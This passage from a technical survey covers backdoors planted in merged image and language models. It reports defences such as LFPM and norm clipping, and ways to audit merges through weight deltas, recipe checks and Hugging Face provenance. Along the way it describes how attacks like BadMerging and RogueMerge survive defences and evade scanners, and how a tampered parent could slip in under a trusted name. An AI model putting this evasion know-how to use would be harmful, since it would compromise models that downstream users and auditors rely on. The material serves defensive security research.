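Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test their defence on attacks designed for merging. It is called LFPM, for linear feature path minimization, and it also adds a specially trained model to the merge. The defender starts from the merged model, which may contain a backdoor, and 10,000 images from the general photo collection ImageNet. They learn a pattern that upsets the merged model's internal features when attached to these images, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. Then they fine-tune a new model from the base to classify the images correctly with and without the pattern. During this training they blend the new model's features with those of the merged model in varying proportions, and the blend has to give the right answer too. The final weights are

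$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{merged}}$ is the merged model's weights minus the base weights, $\tau_{\text{anti}}$ is the new model's task vector, and $\alpha$ sets the mixture. The formula dilutes the attacker's changes by the factor $1-\alpha$ and adds a vector that works against them. The blending turns BadMerging's feature interpolation around, so that the disturbed images land in the correct class at every mixture.

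In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues merged six image models with task arithmetic. The attacker contributed the CIFAR100 model and targeted one class of car from a task that someone else had contributed. The adaptive attack is a stronger version of BadMerging designed with LFPM in mind. SAM and PAM are general training methods that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is the mean over the six tasks.

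| Defence | BadMerging: ASR | Accuracy | LoBAM: ASR | Accuracy | Adaptive attack: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 63.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| Vector subtraction | 64.2 | 42.9 | 8.6 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 44.0 |
| SAU | 63.0 | 47.0 | 7.3 | 49.2 | 99.2 | 54.9 |
| SAM | 10.0 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.1 |
| PAM | 4.4 | 46.7 | 3.1 | 52.2 | 18.1 | 49.1 |
| LFPM | 0.5 | 58.7 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 2.4 | 57.1 |

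LFPM clearly did best against BadMerging, and it still worked when the attacker prepared for it. Against LoBAM, which relies on an enlarged backdoor vector, SAM and PAM did as well as LFPM. Vector subtraction reduced the model's accuracy by about a third here, far more than in the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, presumably because the defender subtracted more.

BadMerging's tuned trigger fooled the separate car model on 79% of images, even though that model had no backdoor. To reach 0.5%, LFPM therefore had to both undo the attacker's changes and repair the weakness in the base model that the trigger exploits. Adding more parents for unrelated tasks cannot repair that weakness.

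The repair lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on pets, scenes and CIFAR100 stayed within 0.4 points of the undefended merge, but it dropped from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. The defender's training images were ordinary photographs, so the tasks whose images look least like them probably lost the most accuracy, and a more varied image set might reduce the loss. The merge was already poor before the repair compared with the six separate models, which averaged 83%. These results come from the team that designed LFPM and cover only CLIP. Nobody has shown that the method works on language models, where the simulated trigger would have to be something other than a pattern attached to an image.

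### Clipping, fine-tuning and distilling language models

For language models, the best evidence on backdoors that survive merging comes from papers that propose attacks. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues tested several general-purpose defences against their own attack in a task-arithmetic merge of four Llama-3-8B models. Utility in the table is the merged model's average score on its ordinary tasks, as a percentage of the base model's. A merge of clean models scored 123%.

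| Defence | Backdoor success rate (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 |
| Norm clipping, loose limit | 80.0 | 130 |
| Norm clipping, medium limit | 40.5 | 123 |
| Norm clipping, tight limit | 0.0 | 112 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3 | 132 |
| Distillation | 59.8 | 130 |

Norm clipping sets a maximum length for task vectors and scales down any that exceed it. It comes from federated learning, where it stops a participant from submitting a greatly enlarged update. The defender needs only the base model and the parents, and the calculation takes almost no time.

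Zhang and colleagues call the loss of utility from clipping prohibitive, at about 10 points under the medium limit and 20 under the tight one. That seems too harsh, because they measure the loss from the backdoored merge, which happened to perform better than a clean one. Under the medium limit, the clipped merge scores 123, the same as a clean merge without clipping. The tight limit removes the backdoor completely and leaves utility at 112, which is still above the base model and about 9% below the clean merge. Some defenders would accept that loss. A fairer comparison would also clip a merge of clean models, because the limit may shorten useful vectors as well.

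A stronger objection is that clipping works much less well on other attacks. One version of RogueMerge makes the merged model comply with jailbreak prompts without a trigger. Its success rate fell from 69.8% to 40.3% at the medium limit and 29.5% at the tight one. Another version makes the model reveal its hidden instructions, and its success rate fell only from 78% to 66% at the tight limit. Clean merges revealed theirs less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack on hidden instructions doesn't depend on large changes to the weights.

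Fine-tuning the attacker's model on clean instructions before merging had almost no effect on the backdoor, and training for longer didn't help. This fits the CBA result above. Clean data contain no triggers, so the training doesn't penalise the model for how it responds to them. In distillation, the defender trains the suspect model to imitate a trusted one, in this case a smaller Llama model with three billion parameters. Distillation cut the attack's success rate to about 60%, which would still leave the backdoor reliable enough to use.

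### Looking for the backdoor

A defender who can't reliably remove a backdoor could still try to detect it and discard the model. Scanners for language models try to reconstruct the attacker's trigger or reply. BAIT, for instance, uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible outputs to reconstruct replies an attacker might have planted, then scores each one. It treats scores above 0.85 as suspicious, but RogueMerge's planted reply scored 0.38. Another tool's 20 best guesses for the trigger didn't include the real one. Zhang and colleagues think that training on simulated merges weakens the signals BAIT relies on.

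Direct testing with harmful prompts works well when a model is unusually easy to jailbreak without a trigger, because the tester sees the same failures that the attacker wants to exploit. But when Zhang and colleagues tied this behaviour to a secret word, the attacker's model scored within about 2 points of a clean one in tests without the word, and the merged model scored within 3.5 points. With the word, attacks were about as successful as they had been when no trigger was needed. Passing these tests therefore can't show that a model has no backdoor.

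Comparing the parents' weights is not an easy way to detect the backdoor. The malicious task vector's average distance from the other task vectors was within the range for clean ones.

### Should the defender test the parents or the merged model?

Merge-activated backdoors work only after merging. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a detector could separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. The detector's AUROC was between 50 and 57 on the parent model and above 94 on the merged model. An AUROC of 50 is chance, and 100 is perfect separation.

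The detector in that experiment worked on individual prompts, half of which contained the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat the experiment before release, but could run such a detector on the prompts users send to the merged model, some of which might contain the trigger. So the detector's high score on the merged model is a reason to monitor the model in use, but weaker evidence that a scan before release would have caught the backdoor.

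A merged model can also have a vulnerability that none of its parents shows on its own, even when no attacker has tampered with them. For example, BadMerging's tuned trigger hardly ever fooled an honestly trained CIFAR100 model, but after that model was merged with five others using one particular method, the trigger worked on about half of the images. Certifying that every parent is clean is therefore weak evidence that the merged model is safe.

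The parents need testing as well as the merged model. A backdoored parent contains the backdoor at full strength, while merging may dilute it enough that a scanner misses it even though it still fires on some inputs. Testing the parents also shows which contributor to reject. Otherwise, the defender has to find the source by leaving out one parent at a time, then merging and testing the rest. With ten parents, that means ten more merges and ten more rounds of testing. The merges take little compute, but the testing may take much more.

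A sensible routine is to scan each parent, merge those that pass, and then run the same tests on the exact weights that will be released. If the coefficients or the merging method change, the old result may no longer apply, since a backdoor can work at two coefficients and fail at one between them. If the defender trusts enough of the parents, merging only those gives a baseline for ordinary errors. Any cleaning, such as fine-tuning or clipping, should come before the final test because it changes the weights again.

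A scan can miss a backdoor, and good scores on ordinary tasks are no evidence against one, so precautions make sense even when every test comes back clean. The most useful precaution is probably to include several independently made models for each important task, as this worked for both text and image models and doesn't depend on identifying the backdoored model. For language models, the defender can also try norm clipping at a few limits and keep the strictest one whose loss of utility is acceptable.

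## Which model should a merged release be compared with?

An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a released model, can look for a backdoor in the model's behaviour, using scanners and test prompts, or in its weights. The usual way to check the weights is to subtract the public base model's weights from the release's and study the difference, which comes from fine-tuning. A merged release has several parents, which may have different bases, so it is less obvious which model to subtract.

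### Why auditors subtract a base model

Fine-tuning moves each weight so little that a backdoored model's raw weights look almost the same as its base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, worked with the delta instead. They split the delta of each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength, with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

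Each term describes one change in the layer's behaviour. When the layer's input resembles the pattern $v_i$, the layer now adds the vector $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They recorded the normal range of a model's internal activity along each direction, then flagged any prompt that produced activity outside that range.

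The test used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The method flagged at least 93% of triggered replies in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. When the base model was not subtracted, detection ranged from perfect to almost random, depending on the model.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated such directions into words. They trained one model to bring up whales whenever a trigger appeared, so a good method should put "whale" near the top of its list. Their best method put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. A related method for finding the trigger ranked it just as high in control models, which were trained on the same triggered prompts but with normal answers. Finding a trigger phrase in a delta therefore shows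 that the model learned to recognise the phrase, but the auditor still has to check what the model does in response.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for a backdoor's trigger by measuring how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this measure alone was nearly useless, because the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore used several clean fine-tunes to establish a normal range for each token and looked for a token that stood out from its range. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. An attacker who added Khilar's measure to the training objective evaded the method without weakening the backdoor.

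All three methods assume that the suspect model is a fine-tune of one known base. Khilar's method is also sensitive to how the model was made. It flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the comparison models, until Khilar rescaled the deltas to a common length. A merge differs from an ordinary fine-tune by more than its training settings, so testing one would probably require a normal range built from clean merges.

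### Four subtractions

Suppose a merged model $M$ has two parents, $P_1$ and $P_2$, that share the base model $B$. If their task vectors are $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and their merging coefficients are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, an auditor can compute three deltas:

$$M - B = \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2,$$
$$M - P_1 = (\lambda_1 - 1)\,\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2,$$
$$M - P_2 = \lambda_1\tau_1 + (\lambda_2 - 1)\,\tau_2.$$

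The delta from the base contains everything the parents added, but mixes their contributions. The delta from one parent contains the other parent's contribution and, with the sign reversed, the part of the first parent's skill that the merge left out.

The auditor can also subtract the merge that the publisher declared. If the declared coefficients are $\hat\lambda_1$ and $\hat\lambda_2$, the recipe residual is

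$$R = M - \left(B + \hat\lambda_1\tau_1 + \hat\lambda_2\tau_2\right).$$

The recipe residual shows anything in the release that the declared recipe does not account for, such as an extra parent or later training. A backdoor inside a declared parent does not appear in it, because the subtraction removes that parent's whole contribution.

### A worked example

In a toy example, each model has only three weights. The base is $B = (0,0,0)$ and the clean parent is $P_1 = (4,0,0)$. The other parent, $P_2 = (0,2,1)$, has a useful skill in the second weight and a backdoor in the third. The release is the average of the two parents, $M = (2,1,0.5)$.

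| Subtraction | Result | Length | Backdoor's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_2 - B$ | (0, 2, 1) | 2.24 | 20% |
| $M - B$ | (2, 1, 0.5) | 2.29 | 4.8% |
| $M - P_1$ | (−2, 1, 0.5) | 2.29 | 4.8% |
| $M - P_2$ | (2, −1, −0.5) | 2.29 | 4.8% |
| $M$ minus the full recipe | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| $M$ minus a recipe with only $P_1$ at 0.5 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 20% |

The release is equally far from the base and from both parents, so distance cannot identify the base. This happens in any equal merge of two parents whose task vectors are at right angles, as task vectors for different tasks nearly are. With other recipes, distance can give the wrong answer. If the task vectors are also equally long, a 70/30 merge is closer to the more heavily weighted parent than to the base. An equal merge of ten such parents is closest to the base.

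Comparing whole weights works no better, because fine-tuned models are so similar to their base. In *AttnDiff* (2026), a published merge of three models had a weight similarity between 0.9989 and 0.9992 with every parent, where 1 is the maximum. Methods that reconstruct family trees, such as those in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), assign one parent to each model, so they cannot represent a merge.

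Angles between models are more informative than distances for identifying the base. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, compared the directions from each model in a family to all the others. Directions from the true base to its descendants are nearly perpendicular to one another. Directions from a descendant to its base and to a sibling are more alike, because both partly undo the descendant's own training. One version of this test identified the base in all 16 families of language models, while choosing the model closest to all the others found it in 13.

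The test was less reliable when a family included a merge, and its accuracy fell to 81% in one setting. Li and colleagues had removed the merge's two parents from the family before the test. With the parents present, the test can fail completely. In the worked example, the directions from $M$ to $P_1$ and $P_2$ are exactly opposite, and the rule would pick $M$ as the base. The opposite directions are a useful clue that $M$ is a merge, because a weighted average of two models always lies on the straight line between them.

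The backdoor's share of the squared delta falls from 20% in $P_2 - B$ to under 5% in $M - B$ because $P_1$'s unrelated change now makes up most of the delta. Halving $P_2$'s contribution doesn't change the share by itself, since it shrinks the useful skill and the backdoor equally. In an average of ten parents with equally long, perpendicular task vectors, the share would be 2%. With ten parents trained for the same task and the cosine similarity of about 0.55 that Pawlak and colleagues measured, it would be about 0.3%, because the skill they share adds up.

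This competition matters for methods that keep only the strongest directions, such as the one Petrowitsch and colleagues use, which keeps four per matrix. A backdoor direction that ranked first in its own parent's delta could rank fifth in a merge of five parents if each of the other four had one slightly stronger direction, and the method would then discard it.

Subtracting $P_2$ makes the backdoor appear with its sign reversed, so an auditor could mistake it for a repair that removed a behaviour from the model. The word lists of Petrowitsch and colleagues would not show whether the behaviour was added or removed, because a singular vector has no fixed sign and they decode it in both directions.

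### Check the recipe, then the parents

Subtracting the full recipe leaves a residual of zero in the example, although the backdoor is still in the release at half strength. Subtracting an incomplete recipe exposes more of the backdoor. If the publisher declares only $P_1$, at a coefficient of 0.5, the residual is $(0,1,0.5)$, which is half of the hidden parent's task vector. The backdoor's share is back to 20% because the subtraction has removed $P_1$'s competing change.

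Listing a false parent also leaves a nonzero residual. For example, if the publisher lists a clean model $(0,2,0)$ in place of $P_2$, the residual is $(0,0,0.5)$, which is the backdoor alone.

The auditor should therefore first check that the declared recipe reproduces the release, and then compare each parent with its own base. If the recipe does reproduce it, the declared parents account for the release, so any backdoor must come from them or from the base. Comparing each parent with its base then lets the auditor look for the backdoor where it is strongest and where there are the fewest other changes.

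The first check is easier for a simple average, because the base model cancels out and the auditor needs only the parents. For the merge of two Qwen models, an auditor could download both parents, average them and compare the result with the release. The auditor needs the base only in the second step, and the two parents can have different bases.

In practice, the residual is rarely exactly zero. Formats such as bfloat16 keep only about eight significant binary digits of each weight, so merging at one precision and saving at another can change the last digit. Before treating a small residual as suspicious, the auditor should repeat the merge with the software version and precision used for the release.

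A large residual doesn't prove that someone acted in bad faith, either. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that reordering a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. A release reordered after merging would fail the recipe check, and it should, because the auditor cannot interpret the weight difference until the publisher explains or undoes the reordering.

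For the second check, the auditor could subtract a clean model for the same task instead of the base. Pawlak and colleagues define the backdoor vector this way, and in the example the subtraction gives $(0,0,1)$. In real models, ordinary variation between training runs may make up most of this difference. Two clean task vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.55 differ by a vector about 95% as long as either one, so Khilar's normal range, built from several clean models, is more useful than a single clean reference.

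### Estimating the coefficients

Some publishers list the parents but not the coefficients. An auditor can then estimate them by least squares, choosing the coefficients that make the unexplained part as small as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N} \left\lVert (M-B) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i (P_i - B) \right\rVert^2.$$

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) take this approach in *modelDNA*. They explain that fitting $M$ directly as a mixture of the parents' full weights is unstable because those weights are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more. Requiring the coefficients, including the base model's, to add up to one turns the problem into the formula above, which uses task vectors.

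Task vectors for different skills are nearly orthogonal, which makes them much easier to tell apart. If they are exactly orthogonal, the auditor can estimate each coefficient separately:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{(M-B)\cdot\tau_i}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2}.$$

In the worked example, this gives $8/16 = 0.5$ for $P_1$ and $2.5/5 = 0.5$ for $P_2$. The estimate for $P_1$ stays at 0.5 even if the auditor doesn't know about $P_2$, whose contribution then ends up in the residual.

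Correlated task vectors make the estimates less certain. If two candidates' task vectors have a cosine similarity of $r$, the typical error in each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The factor is only 1.2 at a similarity of 0.55, the value for two models with the same task, but more than 6 at 0.987.

Fitting the coefficients can also conceal part of a hidden parent's contribution. Suppose two equally long task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.55, the true coefficients are 0.5 each, and the auditor knows only one parent. The fit gives that parent a coefficient of about 0.78, and the residual is 84% as long as the hidden parent's contribution. An auditor who has the declared coefficients should therefore try those first and fit new ones only if the declared recipe fails.

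Bin Adil and Aamir tested their method on published merges, using samples of the parameters instead of complete models. Monarch-7B combines three models with declared merge weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The estimates were close even though two of the task vectors had a correlation of 0.987, probably because the fit averages over a very large number of parameters.

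Estimating the coefficients is easier than proving that a model is a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much a mixture of candidates reduces the residual left by the best single candidate. The reduction is nearly 100% for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge with later fine-tuning. It can reach about 25% for an ordinary fine-tune that isn't a merge, because adding an irrelevant candidate always reduces the residual a little by chance. They therefore require at least 30% before calling a model a merge. The reduction for Monarch-7B was 22%, so it was labelled ambiguous even though the tool had recovered its coefficients almost exactly.

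### Merges that are not weighted sums

Methods such as TIES and DARE edit the task vectors before scaling and adding them, and *αTransfer* (2026) finds that most merging methods follow this pattern. The auditor has to subtract the edited vectors, because subtracting the original ones leaves a residual even when the publisher has been honest.

For TIES, this means running the same trimming and sign check on the same parents. These steps are deterministic, so a correct rerun should match the release except for rounding. The trimming can also remove a backdoor. In the worked example, if TIES kept only the largest number from each parent, it would discard the 1 in $P_2$. The check of $P_2$ against its base would still raise an alarm, so the auditor would have to test the release to find out whether the backdoor remained.

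DARE drops changes at random, so an exact rerun requires the random seed. Without it, the residual contains noise. For a dropped share $p$, the noise at each weight is typically $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the size of the parent's contribution there. Monarch-7B's recipe dropped 40%, so the noise was 0.82 times the size of the contributions, which explains its low score in the test for merges. At $p = 0.9$, the noise would be three times the size of the contributions.

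An auditor without the seed could still check individual weights. When a recipe applies DARE to three parents and then takes a weighted sum, each parent's change is either dropped or scaled up by a known factor, so each weight can have only eight possible values. A value that matches none of them, allowing for rounding, needs another explanation. This check would detect a dense addition, such as a hidden parent, more easily than it would identify it. It would work poorly where rounding is coarse compared with the changes.

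Spherical interpolation (SLERP) moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. The difference is small because the parents are so close together. For two parents of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99, the halfway coefficients are each 0.5013 instead of 0.5. The halfway point is then off the straight line by about 2% of the distance between the parents, and this deviation shrinks as the parents become more alike. An auditor can also rerun the arc formula.

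A more common difficulty is that the mixing ratio can vary across the network. *Darwin Family* (2026) uses a separate ratio for each tensor (a block of weights, such as a single matrix). Fitting one ratio to the whole network would leave a large residual, so the auditor has to fit each tensor separately. Bin Adil and Aamir similarly fitted individual layers of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose recipe changes the ratio from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and feed-forward parts. Their fits followed the published curves closely, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.970. The worst feed-forward mismatch was in the first layer, where the two parents were almost identical, so nearly any ratio fitted.

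### Stacked layers, nested merges and later training

People also build models by stacking layers from different parents, which the MergeKit library calls passthrough. Subtracting the base model's weights fails if the new model has more layers than the base. SOLAR-10.7B, for instance, has 48 layers and was built from a 32-layer model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports the mismatch and doesn't try to match up the layers.

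If the auditor has the recipe, they can compare each layer with the one it was copied from, and the difference should be zero. Copying keeps a backdoor's weight changes in a layer at full strength, but the backdoor might not work because the layers before and after it may be different. The auditor has to compare the parents with their bases and also test the finished stack.

A similar alignment problem affects the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. When the parents have vocabularies of different sizes, MergeKit by default cuts the matrix to the smallest size. The auditor has to cut the parents' matrices in the same way before subtracting. The release loses any extra token that only the backdoored parent had, including one that an attacker had chosen as a trigger.

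When a parent is itself a merge, it may have no single base, so the auditor has to trace it back to the fine-tuned models behind it. If all the merges are weighted sums, the coefficients from successive stages multiply. For example, averaging the $M$ of the worked example with another model would give $P_2$ a coefficient of 0.25. If any stage used TIES or DARE, the auditor has to rerun the stages in order, because merging all the original parents in one step would give a different result.

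A fit can be misleading when the list of candidate parents leaves out a generation. AlphaMonarch-7B's true parent is Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch-7B among the candidates, its coefficient was 1.000 and those of two unrelated decoys were almost zero. When they tested older ancestors without Monarch-7B, the fit spread the weight among them, and one had a coefficient of 0.44. An auditor could easily have mistaken these coefficients for a merge recipe, although the tool did not classify the model as a merge.

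Fine-tuning after a merge is easier to handle if the auditor can rebuild the merge. If $\varphi$ is the weight changes from the later training, the release is the merge plus $\varphi$, and the recipe residual is exactly $\varphi$. The auditor can then treat the rebuilt merge as the base of an ordinary fine-tune and use the methods for a single base. A backdoor added during the later training appears at full strength in the residual.

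Without a complete recipe, the auditor can't tell later training from an undeclared parent. The residual $(0,1,0.5)$ in the worked example could equally be half of a hidden parent's task vector or the whole result of further fine-tuning. The publisher would have to supply either the missing parent or the model from before the fine-tuning.

### A pre-trained or an instruction-tuned base

Companies often release both a pre-trained model and a version further trained to follow instructions. Many fine-tunes start from the instruction-tuned version. In at least five of the 16 families that Li and colleagues studied, the root is a chat or instruction-tuned model, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

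Subtracting the pre-trained model from a fine-tune of this kind leaves all the instruction training in the delta. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the deltas between three instruction-tuned models and their pre-trained versions. Depending on the model, 47% to 67% of the directions had descriptions that mentioned multilingual text. Others concerned refusals, mathematics, emojis and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would have to stand out among these legitimate changes, some of which also concern refusals.

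Suppose that, in the worked example, instruction training also changes a fourth number from 0 to 6, and both parents start from the instruction-tuned model. The backdoor makes up 20% of $P_2$'s squared delta when $P_2$ is compared with the instruction-tuned model, as before, but only 2.4% when it is compared with the pre-trained model. For the merged release, the same switch lowers the share from 4.8% to 0.6%. Averaging doesn't shrink the change from instruction training, because both parents contain all of it.

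The right base for each parent is the exact checkpoint its fine-tuning started from. If one parent came from the pre-trained model and the other from the instruction-tuned version, the auditor needs both of those checkpoints. A merge can use a common reference in its arithmetic even when that reference is wrong for auditing the parents, so a zero recipe residual doesn't show that the declared base is the best model to compare them with.

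### What no delta can show

The trigger that Zhang and colleagues tuned in BadMerging exploits a weakness in the base model and works even on the untouched base model. Subtracting the weights of one model from those of another with the same base cancels whatever they share, so the difference cannot reveal this part of the attack.

In the invented scores used earlier, the trigger gave the attacker's label 1.2 points through the base model, and backdoor training added $4\lambda$ points. A delta contains only the changes that produce the $4\lambda$ points. Those changes account for half of the trigger's 2.4-point effect at $\lambda = 0.3$ and a quarter of its effect at $\lambda = 0.1$. As the merge dilutes the attacker's contribution, a larger share of the trigger's effect comes from the base model and is missing from the delta.

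Choosing a different reference does not solve the problem. The other parents come from the same base, so subtracting their weights also cancels the weakness inherited from it. A model from an unrelated base has its units in a different order, so subtracting its weights gives a difference with no useful meaning. A clean model trained for the attacker's own task helps slightly more. Its training repaired most of the weakness, so the difference would include that repair, mixed with the backdoor and ordinary variation.

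The auditor has to run the models to find the weakness itself. One way is to optimise a trigger against the base model, as the attacker would, and then try it on the parents and the release. A trigger that works on both the base and the release points to an inherited weakness. Failing to find a trigger is weaker evidence that there is no weakness, because the attacker may have optimised for a different target class or used a stronger search.

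## How can a merged model's parents be recorded or recovered?

An auditor can check a merge against its recipe only after learning which models went into it. Publishers can name the parents on the model's page, but many don't, and Hugging Face doesn't check the names they list. An auditor who doubts the list can sometimes identify the parents by comparing the merged model's weights or answers with those of candidate models.

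### What the model card contains

Models on Hugging Face usually come with a model card, a text file that starts with a block of machine-readable fields. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, publishers use the `base_model` field to name the model they started from, or list two or more models for a merge. Hugging Face uses this field to infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (such as a LoRA), a quantized copy (the same weights at lower precision) or a merge. The publisher can override the inferred type. Visitors can look up every model that declares a given model as its source.

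For a merge, the field lists the parent models despite its name, but it cannot record the merging coefficients. It is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that Hugging Face does not verify it.

The 2024 version of MergeKit (Goddard, 2024) automatically writes a model card with the merging method, the list of models and the full recipe. It fills the card's `base_model` field with every model in the recipe that exists on Hugging Face. If the recipe names a base for the arithmetic, that model appears in the same list as the parents, so the field alone doesn't show which is which. Releases often include the recipe as a separate file too. In mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, the recipe file is 433 bytes and the weights are 16.1 GB.

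The `base_model` field omits parents that exist only on the publisher's computer. The hosting service FriendliAI lists a merge of four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, one each for general use, safety, mathematics and multilingual text. Its recipe identifies all four by folders such as "/scratch/final_project/code". Goddard's code would list only Qwen3-1.7B in the field, so the merge could be mistaken for an ordinary fine-tune. Nobody without access to those folders can rebuild the merge.

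The model card that MergeKit generates can link to the wrong parent. If a folder on the publisher's computer has the same name as a public model, MergeKit merges the local copy, but the card links to the public model. An attacker could use this to slip a tampered parent into a merge under a trusted name, although editing the card by hand is simpler. According to the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, users can change the generated card or rewrite it entirely, and an option in *mergekit/options.py* (Goddard, 2024) turns off card generation. The card helps honest publishers document their work, but an auditor can't treat it as proof of a model's parents.

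### How often the record is missing

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found the `base_model` field on 568,496 of them, or 29.6%. An earlier, smaller count in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that over 60% of models lacked information about their ancestry. Some of these models have no ancestor because they were trained from scratch, so the share of undocumented fine-tunes and merges is lower than these figures suggest. Both figures cover models of every kind, and merges may be documented more often than average because MergeKit fills in the field.

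It is much harder to say how often a declared parent is false. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or incorrect. That figure counts missing and incorrect entries together and covers several fields, so it doesn't give an error rate for parents.

Merges of merges need records that go back more than one generation. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software, and found that under 32% traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. It also found that metadata is often in the wrong place rather than missing. For example, a publisher might name the parents in the model card's text, where an automatic search of the `base_model` field would miss them.

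Volunteers fill in some of the missing parent records. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, thesunday proposed listing one merged model's parents on its card so that people could trace its genealogy, and the change was accepted. This works only if somebody still knows what the parents were.

### Why a recipe may not rebuild the weights

*Arcee's MergeKit* presents its recipes as easy to repeat and share. This is nearly true for a simple average, if the parents are still available unchanged.

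Publishers can replace a model's files under the same name or delete the model, so the version of a parent used in a merge may no longer be available. MergeKit lets a recipe pin a parent to one version by adding "@" and the version's identifier after the name. Without the pin, a later rebuild uses whatever version is current. A mismatch between the rebuilt and published models could then mean that the publisher lied or that a parent has changed since the merge. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites earlier research that found no consistent versioning among models on Hugging Face, so this problem is probably common.

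A bigger obstacle is that an auditor needs the random seed to repeat a DARE merge. In Goddard's code, users can set a seed when they start the merge, but there is none by default, and it isn't part of the recipe that goes into the card. Some users have noticed this, and the community group Merge Crew added a random seed to its example recipe. Even the right seed may not be enough, since a processor and a graphics card can produce different random numbers from the same seed.

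The recipe can also set the number format for the calculation. If it doesn't, the auditor may have to try more than one format before the last digits match.

### Following one release through its recipe

mergekit-community's *mergekit-dare_ties-ymiqjtz* is a language model with 7.24 billion parameters and a published recipe. It has three parents, Calme-7B-Instruct-v0.9, dolphin-2.8-mistral-7b-v02 and OpenHermes-2.5-neural-chat-v3-3-Slerp, each with a weight of one third. The method is DARE followed by the sign check from TIES. DARE keeps 53% of each parent's changes, measured from a model called Not-WizardLM-2-7B, and MergeKit does the arithmetic in float16, which stores each number in two bytes. The recipe contains no seed and doesn't pin any model to a version.

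An auditor would start by downloading the release, the three parents and Not-WizardLM-2-7B. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes about 14.5 GB, for a total of about 72 GB. Without the seed, the auditor has to check individual weights against the values the recipe could produce.

Suppose a weight is 0.0200 in Not-WizardLM-2-7B and 0.0212, 0.0194 and 0.0203 in the three parents. The parents' changes are then +0.0012, −0.0006 and +0.0003. DARE keeps each change with probability 0.53 and divides the ones it keeps by 0.53. The sign check then drops the changes whose sign has the smaller total, and each remaining change is multiplied by one third.

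| Changes that DARE keeps | Merged weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020000 | 10.4% |
| First parent only, or first and second | 0.020755 | 24.9% |
| Second parent only, or second and third | 0.019623 | 24.9% |
| Third parent only | 0.020189 | 11.7% |
| First and third parents, or all three | 0.020943 | 28.1% |

Rounding to float16 moves numbers of this size by less than 0.00001, so the five values stay distinct. If the release has 0.0215 at this position, the recipe doesn't explain it. A software difference might explain one such weight, but if most weights match none of their allowed values, either the recipe lists a wrong model or somebody trained the release further after merging.

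The first row gives a simpler check. DARE drops all three changes at about a tenth of the positions ($0.47^3 \approx 0.104$), and at those positions the release keeps the weight of Not-WizardLM-2-7B. If the release matches Not-WizardLM-2-7B at far fewer positions, the auditor has the wrong base or the wrong recipe.

Even after a successful match, the parents would still need checking, and the recipe helps least with that. The third parent's name suggests that it is a merge of OpenHermes 2.5 and neural-chat v3-3. The second seems to come from version 0.2 of Mistral 7B, and the others may come from a different version. Judging by the names, comparing each parent with its starting point would require at least four more models, for a total of about 130 GB.

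An auditor should also check Not-WizardLM-2-7B as a fourth parent, although the recipe calls it the base. It appears to be someone's fine-tune rather than a company's pre-trained model. The other three parents' merge weights add up to one, so the base's contribution largely cancels on average, but the release contains the base's exact values at a tenth of the positions.

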